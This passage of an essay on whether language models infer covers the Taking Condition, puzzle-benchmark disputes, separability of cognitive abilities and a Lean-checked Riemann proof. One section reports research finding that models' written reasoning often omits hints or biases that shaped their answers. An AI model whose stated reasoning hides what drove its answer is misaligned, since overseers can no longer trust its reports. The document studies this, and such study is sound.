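One belief can cause another without any inference. The belief that the museum opens on Mondays might remind someone of last Monday's visit to the dentist and lead them to believe that they owe the dentist money. The first belief causes the second but does not support it. Boghossian proposed the Taking Condition to exclude such cases. Under this condition, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

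Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why this requirement is hard to satisfy. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He challenges Achilles to make him accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise adds C to the premises and asks why he should accept Z now. Achilles then needs him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, and the notebook holds about a thousand steps.

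If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, it looks much like C. It becomes another premise, and the thinker still has to get from the longer list to the conclusion. The usual lesson is that at some point a reasoner has to draw a conclusion without first consulting a belief that permits the step. Lean, the language of Axiom's computer-checked proof, works this way. Its kernel is programmed to go from p and "if p then q" to q, and it needs no premise stating that the step is allowed.

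Ordinary human reasoning fits the condition badly too. Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless inferences, such as when an adult learns that it rained overnight and immediately concludes that the streets are wet, apparently without any separate state of taking the rain to support that conclusion. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, rejects the condition but wants to keep the observation that makes it attractive, which is that something has gone wrong with a person who says, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so."

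In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a less demanding account, in which the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by a rule built into the system's architecture. They argue that following such a rule is already an implicit way of taking the premises to support the conclusion. They count this taking as explicit only when the thinker is also disposed to endorse the transition.

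An assessor would look for different things in a machine under each of these accounts. If taking is an explicit belief, the machine must represent the fact that the premises support the conclusion, and this state must guide what it concludes. A chatbot that writes "therefore" gives little evidence of this, since the word is common in its training text. If a built-in rule is enough, then a simple theorem-proving program makes inferences. Some philosophers find this too permissive because the program only rearranges symbols according to their shapes. It is debatable whether language models have "built-in" rules, since their architecture contains only general-purpose arithmetic and any rules of inference they follow came from training. On either account, the premises must bring about the conclusion in a way that would also work for other premises, which an assessor can test by changing the premises.

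### Telling inference from recall

A right answer may come from memory, and a machine that had stored every answer, like Block's lookup table, would never need to infer. The simplest check is to change a question's surface details. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school arithmetic questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. Memory probably helped with the originals, but memory of the exact wording cannot explain why the better models still got most of the new questions right.

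The same researchers added irrelevant remarks to questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Scores on such questions fell by as much as 65%.

Another test changes the rules of a familiar task. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100 because each column carries at nine. GPT-4 was far less accurate than in base 10, although the method is the same. The drop shows that much of its skill depended on the familiar case. It does not show that GPT-4 had no method, since most people would also do worse in base 9.

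People are also swayed by content that has no bearing on the logic. Many accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", but reject the same argument with "dogs" in place of "roses". In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Only D and 7 could break the rule, and most people fail to choose both. They do much better when the rule is about who may drink beer. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models of the time showed similar content effects and were more accurate when the content supported the logically correct answer. Those models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because anyone who takes a content effect as proof that a model cannot reason would have to say the same about people. Burnell and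 colleagues cite this work when they recommend that tests of each ability vary in structure and format.

Another test is to make the problem larger, since a method should work at any size, whereas stored answers cover only some sizes. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to keep leaked test questions from inflating scores, gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. At move 63 it wrote that all the disks were in place, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

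### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles of increasing size to test models that write out long working before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap ends along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

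As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy fell to almost nothing, at about seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, four pieces a side in Checkers Jumping and three pairs in River Crossing. Near these sizes the models also wrote less reasoning than they had on smaller puzzles, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them a method for solving the Hanoi and Checkers puzzles made no real difference.

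The failures were uneven, which suggests some reliance on memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web. The same model made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the final peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the entire solution for ten disks. The model therefore failed on moves it had managed in the smaller puzzle.

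Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet models scored zero for not solving it. With large Hanoi puzzles, a model might stop listing moves early and include a note that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

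Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles, but pointed out that models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards. They also showed that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Yet it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because repeating a simple pattern solves it: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. The number of moves in a solution is therefore a poor guide to how much inference is needed to find it.

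Occasional slips could also produce a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the Tower of Hanoi with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

With p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 8% for eight. A model could follow the right method throughout and its score could still drop sharply, because the test accepts only perfect solutions. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they think real reasoning should decline gradually. But their own formula for the chance of success has the same form and predicts a steep drop for any reasoner who sometimes makes mistakes.

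### Where models stand now

Newer models can solve harder versions of such puzzles. Utsho and colleagues gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. The average success rate fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any Sudoku, and only at the easiest level. Some of the failures may be formatting errors, since any departure from the required layout counted as a wrong answer.

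Errors are also less random than the formula assumes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for Checkers Jumping and asked for one move at a time, with a fresh start for each. Mistakes clustered on a few hard moves, which differed from model to model. A model tended to repeat the same wrong answer on these moves, so voting among many attempts did not help, and GPT-5.2 failed every run with 15 pieces a side. Pushkin and Abbé then had it predict eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagreed, and combined the overlapping predictions. With this change, it solved every run with 15 pieces a side and 80% of runs with 17, which take 323 moves. Because the researchers supplied the strategy and an outside program tracked the board between moves, this is evidence that the model can reliably carry out a plan with support, but not that it can make one.

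The Tower of Hanoi and its solution appear in countless textbooks. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided this problem with random formulas that no model could have seen. Each formula turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single digit

y = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ … ⊕ t_g ⊕ t_(g+1),

where ⊕ means that y is 1 if an odd number of the terms are 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows with their results, and has to find the next term by working out which three of twelve variables it multiplies together. There are 220 possibilities. To see what the new term contributes, the model must first calculate the combined effect of all the known terms and remove it. The table shows how often two leading models of 2026 succeeded, counting four server errors as failures.

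| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

There are 127 known terms and about half are active in any row, so working through all 32 rows means evaluating roughly 2,000 terms. Few people could do that by hand without a mistake. In a further experiment, the researchers let two smaller models see a successful program but not run it, and accuracy fell to near chance. The models could work out what to calculate well enough to write the program, so their difficulty lay mainly in carrying out a long calculation.

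Researchers disagree about whether success with code counts as inference by the model. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools, comparing them to software in an exam where students must integrate by hand. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this resembles concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. An assessor can report scores with and without tools. The score without tools shows how long a chain of steps the model can complete on its own, and the difference between the scores shows how much it gains from handing steps to tools.

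### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model's written working may play no part in producing its answer, even when it looks like inference. One way to check is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the working mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave later models hints to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned using it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

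These results show that a model's working can leave out a cause of its answer. Researchers have to change the steps that do appear to find out whether those steps are causes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, cut a model's working short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model finish. The answer often changed on some sets of questions but hardly ever on others, probably because a capable model can work out an easy answer within its layers before it writes anything. In the late train example, an assessor could change "so it arrives at 10:30" to "so it arrives at 10:20" in the working. If the final answer changes too, the written step was part of the inference; if it doesn't, the model may have inferred the time elsewhere or remembered it.

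A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it has to write out part of any calculation that needs more successive steps than those layers can hold. The text it writes may not be an orderly derivation. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote down a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. Utsho and colleagues saw models state the rules of a puzzle correctly and then break them.

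### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A sceptic could take the puzzle results to show that language models only imitate reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In one form, it states that

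|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x for x ≥ 2,

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x, li(x) is a standard estimate of that number, and C is a constant.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file, two tools confirmed that the file proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

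Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude and Alpöge could not have recalled a proof. Their proof therefore shows that a system containing a language model can reach a new and very difficult conclusion that follows from its premises. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 24 million. A proof of this length is feasible only if someone or something catches the mistakes, which Lean does by rejecting any invalid step. The models that failed in the Hanoi experiments had no such help, and one bad move ruined the attempt.

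It is harder to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work from a simpler version of the problem to one in which two ideas could perhaps be combined. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a different new result along the way, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Both successes were in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. They are much weaker evidence about abduction or analogy, where no kernel can reject a bad explanation or a misleading comparison.

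The proof also doesn't show how Claude reached its suggestions. Lean checks implication, and it would accept the same file however it was produced. Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody yet understood the proof. It remains open whether Claude has general rules that take it from premises to conclusions, as a causal account of inference requires, and whether it took the premises to support the conclusion, as Boghossian's account requires. An assessor could get some evidence on both questions by removing one intermediate result from the proof and asking Claude, without access to Lean, which later results would no longer follow.

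## Whether the four abilities can be separated

Asking Claude which results would no longer follow if a step in a proof failed tests inference, but a good answer also requires Claude to represent the proof correctly and to know where it is unsure. Most tests similarly draw on several abilities. If the four abilities can't be separated, the four scores in a profile may all measure the same thing.

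People who call two abilities separable may mean any of three things. The abilities may differ in concept, so that someone can define one without mentioning the other. They may vary independently in behaviour, so that a score on one does little to predict the score on the other. Or they may rest on different mechanisms, so that damage to the mechanism behind one leaves the other intact.

Two abilities can be highly correlated and still have separate mechanisms. Left-arm and right-arm strength, for example, are different abilities, but people who are strong in one arm are usually strong in the other, so the two scores vary together. Yet each arm has its own muscles, and someone who breaks the left arm can still lift with the right.

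Uneven scores don't settle the matter either. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, distinguishes "horizontal" faculties, such as memory or judgment, which work on any subject, from "vertical" ones, such as an aptitude for music. The four abilities are horizontal. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, denied that horizontal faculties exist. He argued that if memory were a single faculty, anyone good at remembering one kind of thing would be good at remembering every kind. Fodor replies that one faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another. Top chess players remember positions from real games very well, but lose this advantage when the pieces are arranged senselessly, because people remember what they understand. Similarly, a model that finds contradictions in contracts but misses them in timetables may have one ability to detect contradictions and know more about contracts.

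Gall's better argument was that memory and judgment are only features of particular aptitudes, such as the one for music. Fodor compares them to acuity. People have sharp or dull sight and hearing, but nobody has a separate faculty of acuity. Monitoring might likewise be a feature of how well each ability works rather than a separate ability. Some evidence from brain damage suggests this. In 2014, Stephen Fleming and colleagues reported that patients with damage at the very front of the brain were worse than other people at judging their own answers about what they saw, although their answers were just as good. Their judgments about their own memory were not similarly impaired. This separates monitoring from performance, but it also suggests that an assessor should measure monitoring in more than one kind of task.

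### Which abilities need which

The definitions settle some of the conceptual questions. For each ability, the table lists whether a system could have it while lacking one of the others.

| Could a system have… | without representation? | without monitoring? | without contradiction detection? | without inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| representation | – | yes | yes | yes |
| monitoring | no | – | yes | in simple forms |
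| contradiction detection | no | yes | – | only for obvious clashes |
| inference | no | yes | yes | – |

Representation can exist without the other three abilities. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature, but the thermostat doesn't judge its own reliability, compare statements or draw conclusions.

The other three abilities all need representation. Inference starts from what a system already represents. Monitoring needs a state that carries information about the system itself and can be wrong, like the confidence signals in the rats' brains. Contradiction detection can need only a representation of which sentences a document contains. For example, a program with no information about museums or trains could flag any document that contains both a sentence and the same sentence preceded by "It is not true that".

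That program detects contradictions without monitoring itself. It also uses little or no inference, because it only matches strings of letters. It would not detect the contradiction in the late train example, which requires working out that a 90-minute journey starting at 9:00 ends at 10:30, not 11:00.

Contradiction detection and inference are closely connected in logic. A set of statements S implies a conclusion q exactly when S together with not-q is inconsistent, so a perfect detector of inconsistency could check any inference. To check that the train should arrive at 10:30, it would add "the train does not arrive at 10:30" to the departure time and the journey time, and find the three inconsistent. Many theorem-proving programs work this way. However, somebody has to propose 10:30 first, and a detector that could only answer yes or no might have to test many arrival times. Choosing a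 conclusion worth testing is part of inference, as Harman's distinction between inference and implication suggests.

Inference without contradiction detection is easy to build. Datalog is a language for querying databases. Its basic form contains only facts and rules, such as "if the museum opens on a day, the café opens that day", and a Datalog program can derive everything that follows from them. But basic Datalog cannot express that something is false, so its statements can never contradict each other. If a program already held an arrival time of 11:00 and derived an arrival time of 10:30, it would keep both.

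The same program infers without monitoring, since it has no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. It doesn't need one because it hardly ever misapplies a rule. A reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes needs a way to catch them on long tasks, but an external checker can do this, as Lean does for formal mathematical proofs.

It is less clear whether monitoring needs inference. The rat's confidence signal may only reflect how strongly the evidence favoured one smell. People often judge their own knowledge less directly. The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people judge their memory from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and drawing a conclusion from a cue is an inference.

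A particular task can also require several abilities at once, even if they are separable in general. To recognize that the train report does not reveal which figure is false, a system has to see that changing any one of the three figures would remove the contradiction. This takes representation, inference and contradiction detection. If an assessor tested monitoring only with such puzzles, the choice of puzzle would ensure that monitoring never appeared without the other three abilities.

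An assessor can correct for some of these dependencies. Suppose a system reads 100 faulty train reports. Asked directly when the train should arrive, it gives the right time for 80 of them, and it objects unprompted to 60 of those 80. A second system works out only 60 of the times but objects to 57 of those reports. The first system detects more contradictions because it is better at inference. But the second is better at noticing them, since it objected in 95% of the cases where it could work out the time, compared with 75% for the first.

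### Changing one ability and leaving the other alone

In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003), the psychologist Saul Sternberg defines two processes A and B as modules, or separate parts, if each can change independently of the other. His test requires finding one factor that affects A but not B and another that affects B but not A.

In a 1992 experiment by Allen Osman and colleagues, people saw a letter or a digit on the left or right of a screen. They used the side to choose which hand to respond with, and the type of character to decide whether to respond at all. The researchers timed the choice of hand and the decision to respond from electrical activity over the brain's motor areas. When they paired the sides with the hands in an unnatural way, the choice of hand took 121 milliseconds longer, but the decision to respond took only about 3 milliseconds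 longer. When they made the letters and digits harder to tell apart, the decision took 43 milliseconds longer and the choice of hand only 2.5.

Those small effects might not be zero. Sternberg points out that the experiment had only six participants and that the true value of the 2.5-millisecond effect could be as high as 15 milliseconds. Failing to find an effect is good evidence that there is none only if the measurement is precise, and this also applies to tests of machines.

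In that experiment, each process had its own measure, but researchers often have only a combined measure, such as total reaction time. They then need a rule for how the processes contribute to it. If one process finishes before the next begins, the delays to each should add up. Sternberg cites an experiment in which making a digit harder to see added 34 milliseconds to the total and requiring a more complicated response added 25. Making both changes added almost exactly 59 milliseconds.

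For the train reports, the natural rule is multiplication. If a system works out the right time with probability i, and then notices the clash with probability c, it detects a share

D = i × c

of the contradictions. For the first system, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. An assessor can test the rule by making the arithmetic harder, for example by changing the journey from 90 minutes to 87. If this affects only inference, i and D should fall in the same proportion and c should stay at 0.75. To complete Sternberg's test, the assessor also has to find a change that affects c but not i, such as placing the two clock times further apart in the report.

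OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) provides half of such a test for monitoring. Before the final stage of training, which used human feedback, the model's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points. Afterwards it was 7.4. Its average score on a range of exams hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. The training therefore made the model's confidence match its accuracy less closely, with little effect on what it could answer. This is weaker evidence about discrimination, because the model may still have ranked its answers by confidence in the same order. The other half of the test would be a change that made the answers worse but left monitoring as good as before.

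### What a double dissociation proves

Researchers usually can't choose what brain damage changes, so they compare patients. If a patient can no longer recognise faces but still recognises objects, the two abilities may have separate mechanisms. But recognising faces may also be harder, so that any damage affects it first. Another patient who recognises faces but not objects would rule out that explanation. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, and have often treated it as the best evidence for separate parts of the mind.

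Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a counterexample in an artificial neural network that learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Some of its connections carried information forward, from spelling towards meaning, and others formed loops that refined the meaning. In *Commentary on Thomas*, James McClelland and Gary Lupyan explain that concrete words such as "chair" had more features of meaning than abstract words such as "truth", so they made better use of the loops. Damage to the forward connections mainly harmed the abstract words, while damage to the loops mainly harmed the concrete ones. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but someone who saw only the two damaged networks would naturally conclude that each kind had its own module.

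The double dissociation wasn't entirely misleading, because the network did have parts that did different jobs. But it would be a mistake to name those parts after the tasks. If one kind of damage to a language model harmed contradiction detection and another harmed inference, it would be equally hasty to conclude that the model has a contradiction detector, since one task might just involve longer sentences.

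Chance can also produce double dissociations. Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent dissociations in their network, which had only one mechanism, were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher damages 1,000 copies of a network at random and gives each copy two tests. Scores on both tests average 60, and they vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10. About 17 copies will do at least 30 points better on the first test, and about 17 will do at least 30 points better on the second. A researcher who reported only one copy from each group would seem to have found two mechanisms.

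Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't, in general, reliably uncover the structure of a mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. Sternberg's method has the advantage of looking for separate processes within one task, so it doesn't have to assume which processes two tasks share. But Henson (2011), replying to Sternberg in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, points out that showing what data separate modules would produce doesn't prove that only separate modules could produce them.

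### Parts that are nearly independent

Separability can also be a matter of degree. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect each other only weakly. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) gives Simon's two conditions. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends only on the others' overall behaviour, not its details.

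Simon's example was a building whose rooms have thick outer walls and thin partitions inside. Suppose a temperature difference between two corners of a room halves every minute, while a difference between two rooms halves every hour. After ten minutes, the difference inside the room is about a thousandth of what it was, but the difference between the rooms is still 89% of what it was. Someone studying one room can therefore ignore the next room for ten minutes, but not for a day.

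Monitoring may affect representation mainly by guiding learning. A student's sense of which words she knows has little effect on what she remembers during a vocabulary test, but it has a large effect over a term because it guides what she studies. An assessor could therefore find the two abilities independent when testing a machine in one short session, but linked when watching it learn.

Schierwagen doubts that minds and brains are nearly decomposable. He cites the biologist Richard Levins, who around 1970 distinguished between systems assembled from separate parts and systems whose parts have evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". Schierwagen concludes that cognitive science should stop assuming it can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart. His argument could apply to language models, since training adjusts all of a network's connections together to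 reduce a single measure of error. But it goes too far if it means that researchers can never isolate anything, since they have changed one square of Othello-GPT's internal board and correctly predicted its moves. He is right about the more modest point that one function may be spread over many parts and one part may serve several functions.

### Fodor's argument that belief is holistic

Fodor had a different reason for thinking that general reasoning does not divide into modules. He thought perception and the early stages of understanding language are modular, but belief formation is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his argument in steps that reduce to four premises.

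- The central systems of the mind are responsible for settling what to believe.
- Settling what to believe is holistic.
- An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out a holistic process.
- Modules are informationally encapsulated.

A system is informationally encapsulated if it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. Two lines of equal length can look unequal when drawn with arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The visual system evidently can't use what the viewer has learned by measuring.

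Fodor meant two things by "holistic". Belief formation is "isotropic", meaning that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else. In the nineteenth century, for example, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age counted against Darwin's theory because it seemed to leave too little time for evolution. Belief formation is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a hypothesis is supported depends on properties of the whole set of beliefs, such as how simple the set is with the hypothesis included. A system that has to draw on everything a person believes can't be encapsulated. The four premises therefore imply that the central systems are not modular.

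A critic could reject the premise that belief formation is holistic. Fodor based it on an analogy with science, where many people spend years looking for distant connections, but someone deciding whether the café is open considers much less. However, the argument requires only that belief formation be fairly holistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a newspaper report about a bakers' strike could well affect whether someone believes the café is open.

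The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects the premise about modules instead. He counts a system as modular even if it can use some outside information, so long as it can't use all of it. This avoids Fodor's conclusion by changing what "module" means, so Fodor could accept the new definition and still say that the central systems are not modules in his sense. Carruthers also argues that thinking would take impossibly long if each process had access to everything. Richard Samuels replies that a process may have access to all of a person's beliefs without searching them all.

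Fodor's argument is a good reason to expect contradiction detection to depend on what else a system knows, since a belief about bakers can clash with one about a café. But it doesn't show that the four abilities are inseparable. Encapsulation is about which information a process can use, while Sternberg's test is about whether one process can change without the other. Two processes could have access to all the same information, and one could still fail while the other keeps working. Monitoring could be separate in this way. The encyclopedia suggests that a monitoring mechanism might have access to another system's internal workings and still function the same way whatever their details.

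Fodor concluded that the more holistic a process is, the less anybody understands it, and he called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science." He also thought that such processes were poor subjects for the computational models of his time. Language models count at least partly against this second claim. In a transformer, any earlier word of the input can affect how the network processes a later one, so within its input the model is almost the opposite of encapsulated. But language models fit his law, since people built them without understanding how they reach their conclusions.

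### Scores that rise and fall together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain this. A single statistical dimension, called a general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores across tests.

The overlap is especially large between reasoning and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, tested four groups totalling 2,144 people and estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the two. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so reasoning and working memory shared 64% to 81% of their variation. A later analysis by Michael Kane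 and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.72, which means they shared about 52%. Working memory isn't one of the four abilities, but it holds the premises that a person reasons from. Inference in people therefore probably does not vary independently of how much they can represent at once.

A general factor doesn't have to come from a general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent processes, so that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If each test uses a randomly chosen half of the processes, any two tests share about half of what they use and correlate at about 0.5. With five such tests, the first factor accounts for

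(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60%

of the variation, even though only about one process in 32 contributes to all five scores. The four abilities could produce a general factor in the same way if tests of monitoring, contradiction detection and inference all drew on representation.

Language models show a stronger general factor than people do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

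Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger figure with fewer models. He collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component, the weighted total of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of it.

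The calculation gives each component an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it captures. From these one can work out how many dimensions the scores effectively have. If the five benchmarks were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the answer would be 5. If they rose and fell in perfect step, it would be 1. Krakauer's eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so

(4.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03)² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.24.

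Almost all of the difference between models on these benchmarks is along one dimension. Krakauer elsewhere gives a value of 1.9 for the same benchmarks, but his eigenvalues don't support it.

Steady progress from year to year inflates this result. Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models from the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 on each test, and the average on both rises from 30 one year to 70 the next. With equal numbers of models from each year, the variance between years is 20² = 400 and the variance within a year is 10² = 100, so the correlation across all the models is 400/500 = 0.8. The first component then accounts for 90% of the variation, and the effective number of dimensions is about 1.22. These figures are close to Krakauer's, but here they result entirely from the rise in average scores between years.

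Krakauer therefore subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and the effective number of dimensions rose to 1.61. So progress over time explains part of the general factor in his data, but not most of it. However, a straight-line correction may not remove the whole trend.

Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks, including logical deduction, spotting formal fallacies and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he allowed for the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in each model. His analysis then supported six factors, where Krakauer found one. Part of the difference comes from the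 choice of tests, because Krakauer's five benchmarks could not have revealed six factors.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. He bases this on separate analyses of each period, using four benchmarks and leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
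| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer says he can't test it statistically. His comparison with shuffled scores suggests that it is weak evidence. With seven models, 5% of the shuffles produced a first component of at least 64%, and with four models this would happen more often. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it could also reflect the choice of models, or good models scoring close together near the top of an easy benchmark, which leaves less variation to correlate.

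When he removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as further evidence of specialisation, with models gaining one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component makes a result like this almost inevitable. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in it, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark must be offset by low scores on others. Five scores that sum to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

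None of Krakauer's benchmarks tests monitoring or contradiction detection, so his general factor is poor evidence about whether these abilities correlate with inference. The results from Artificial Analysis are more relevant, because the tiny model with the lowest guessing rate was far from the most knowledgeable. However, a guessing rate depends on a model's tendency to decline to answer as well as on its monitoring.

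### Disabling parts of a model

Studies of the brain support a different division, between language and thought. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, and the brain's language areas respond little when people do such tasks. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people. They argued that language models had largely mastered formal competence but were patchier at functional competence.

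This shows that the strong correlation people normally see between fluent language and good reasoning in others needn't come from a shared mechanism, but it doesn't separate any of the four abilities from each other. The judgment about the models predates the results with GPT-5 Pro and the Riemann hypothesis, but the distinction between language and reasoning doesn't depend on that judgment.

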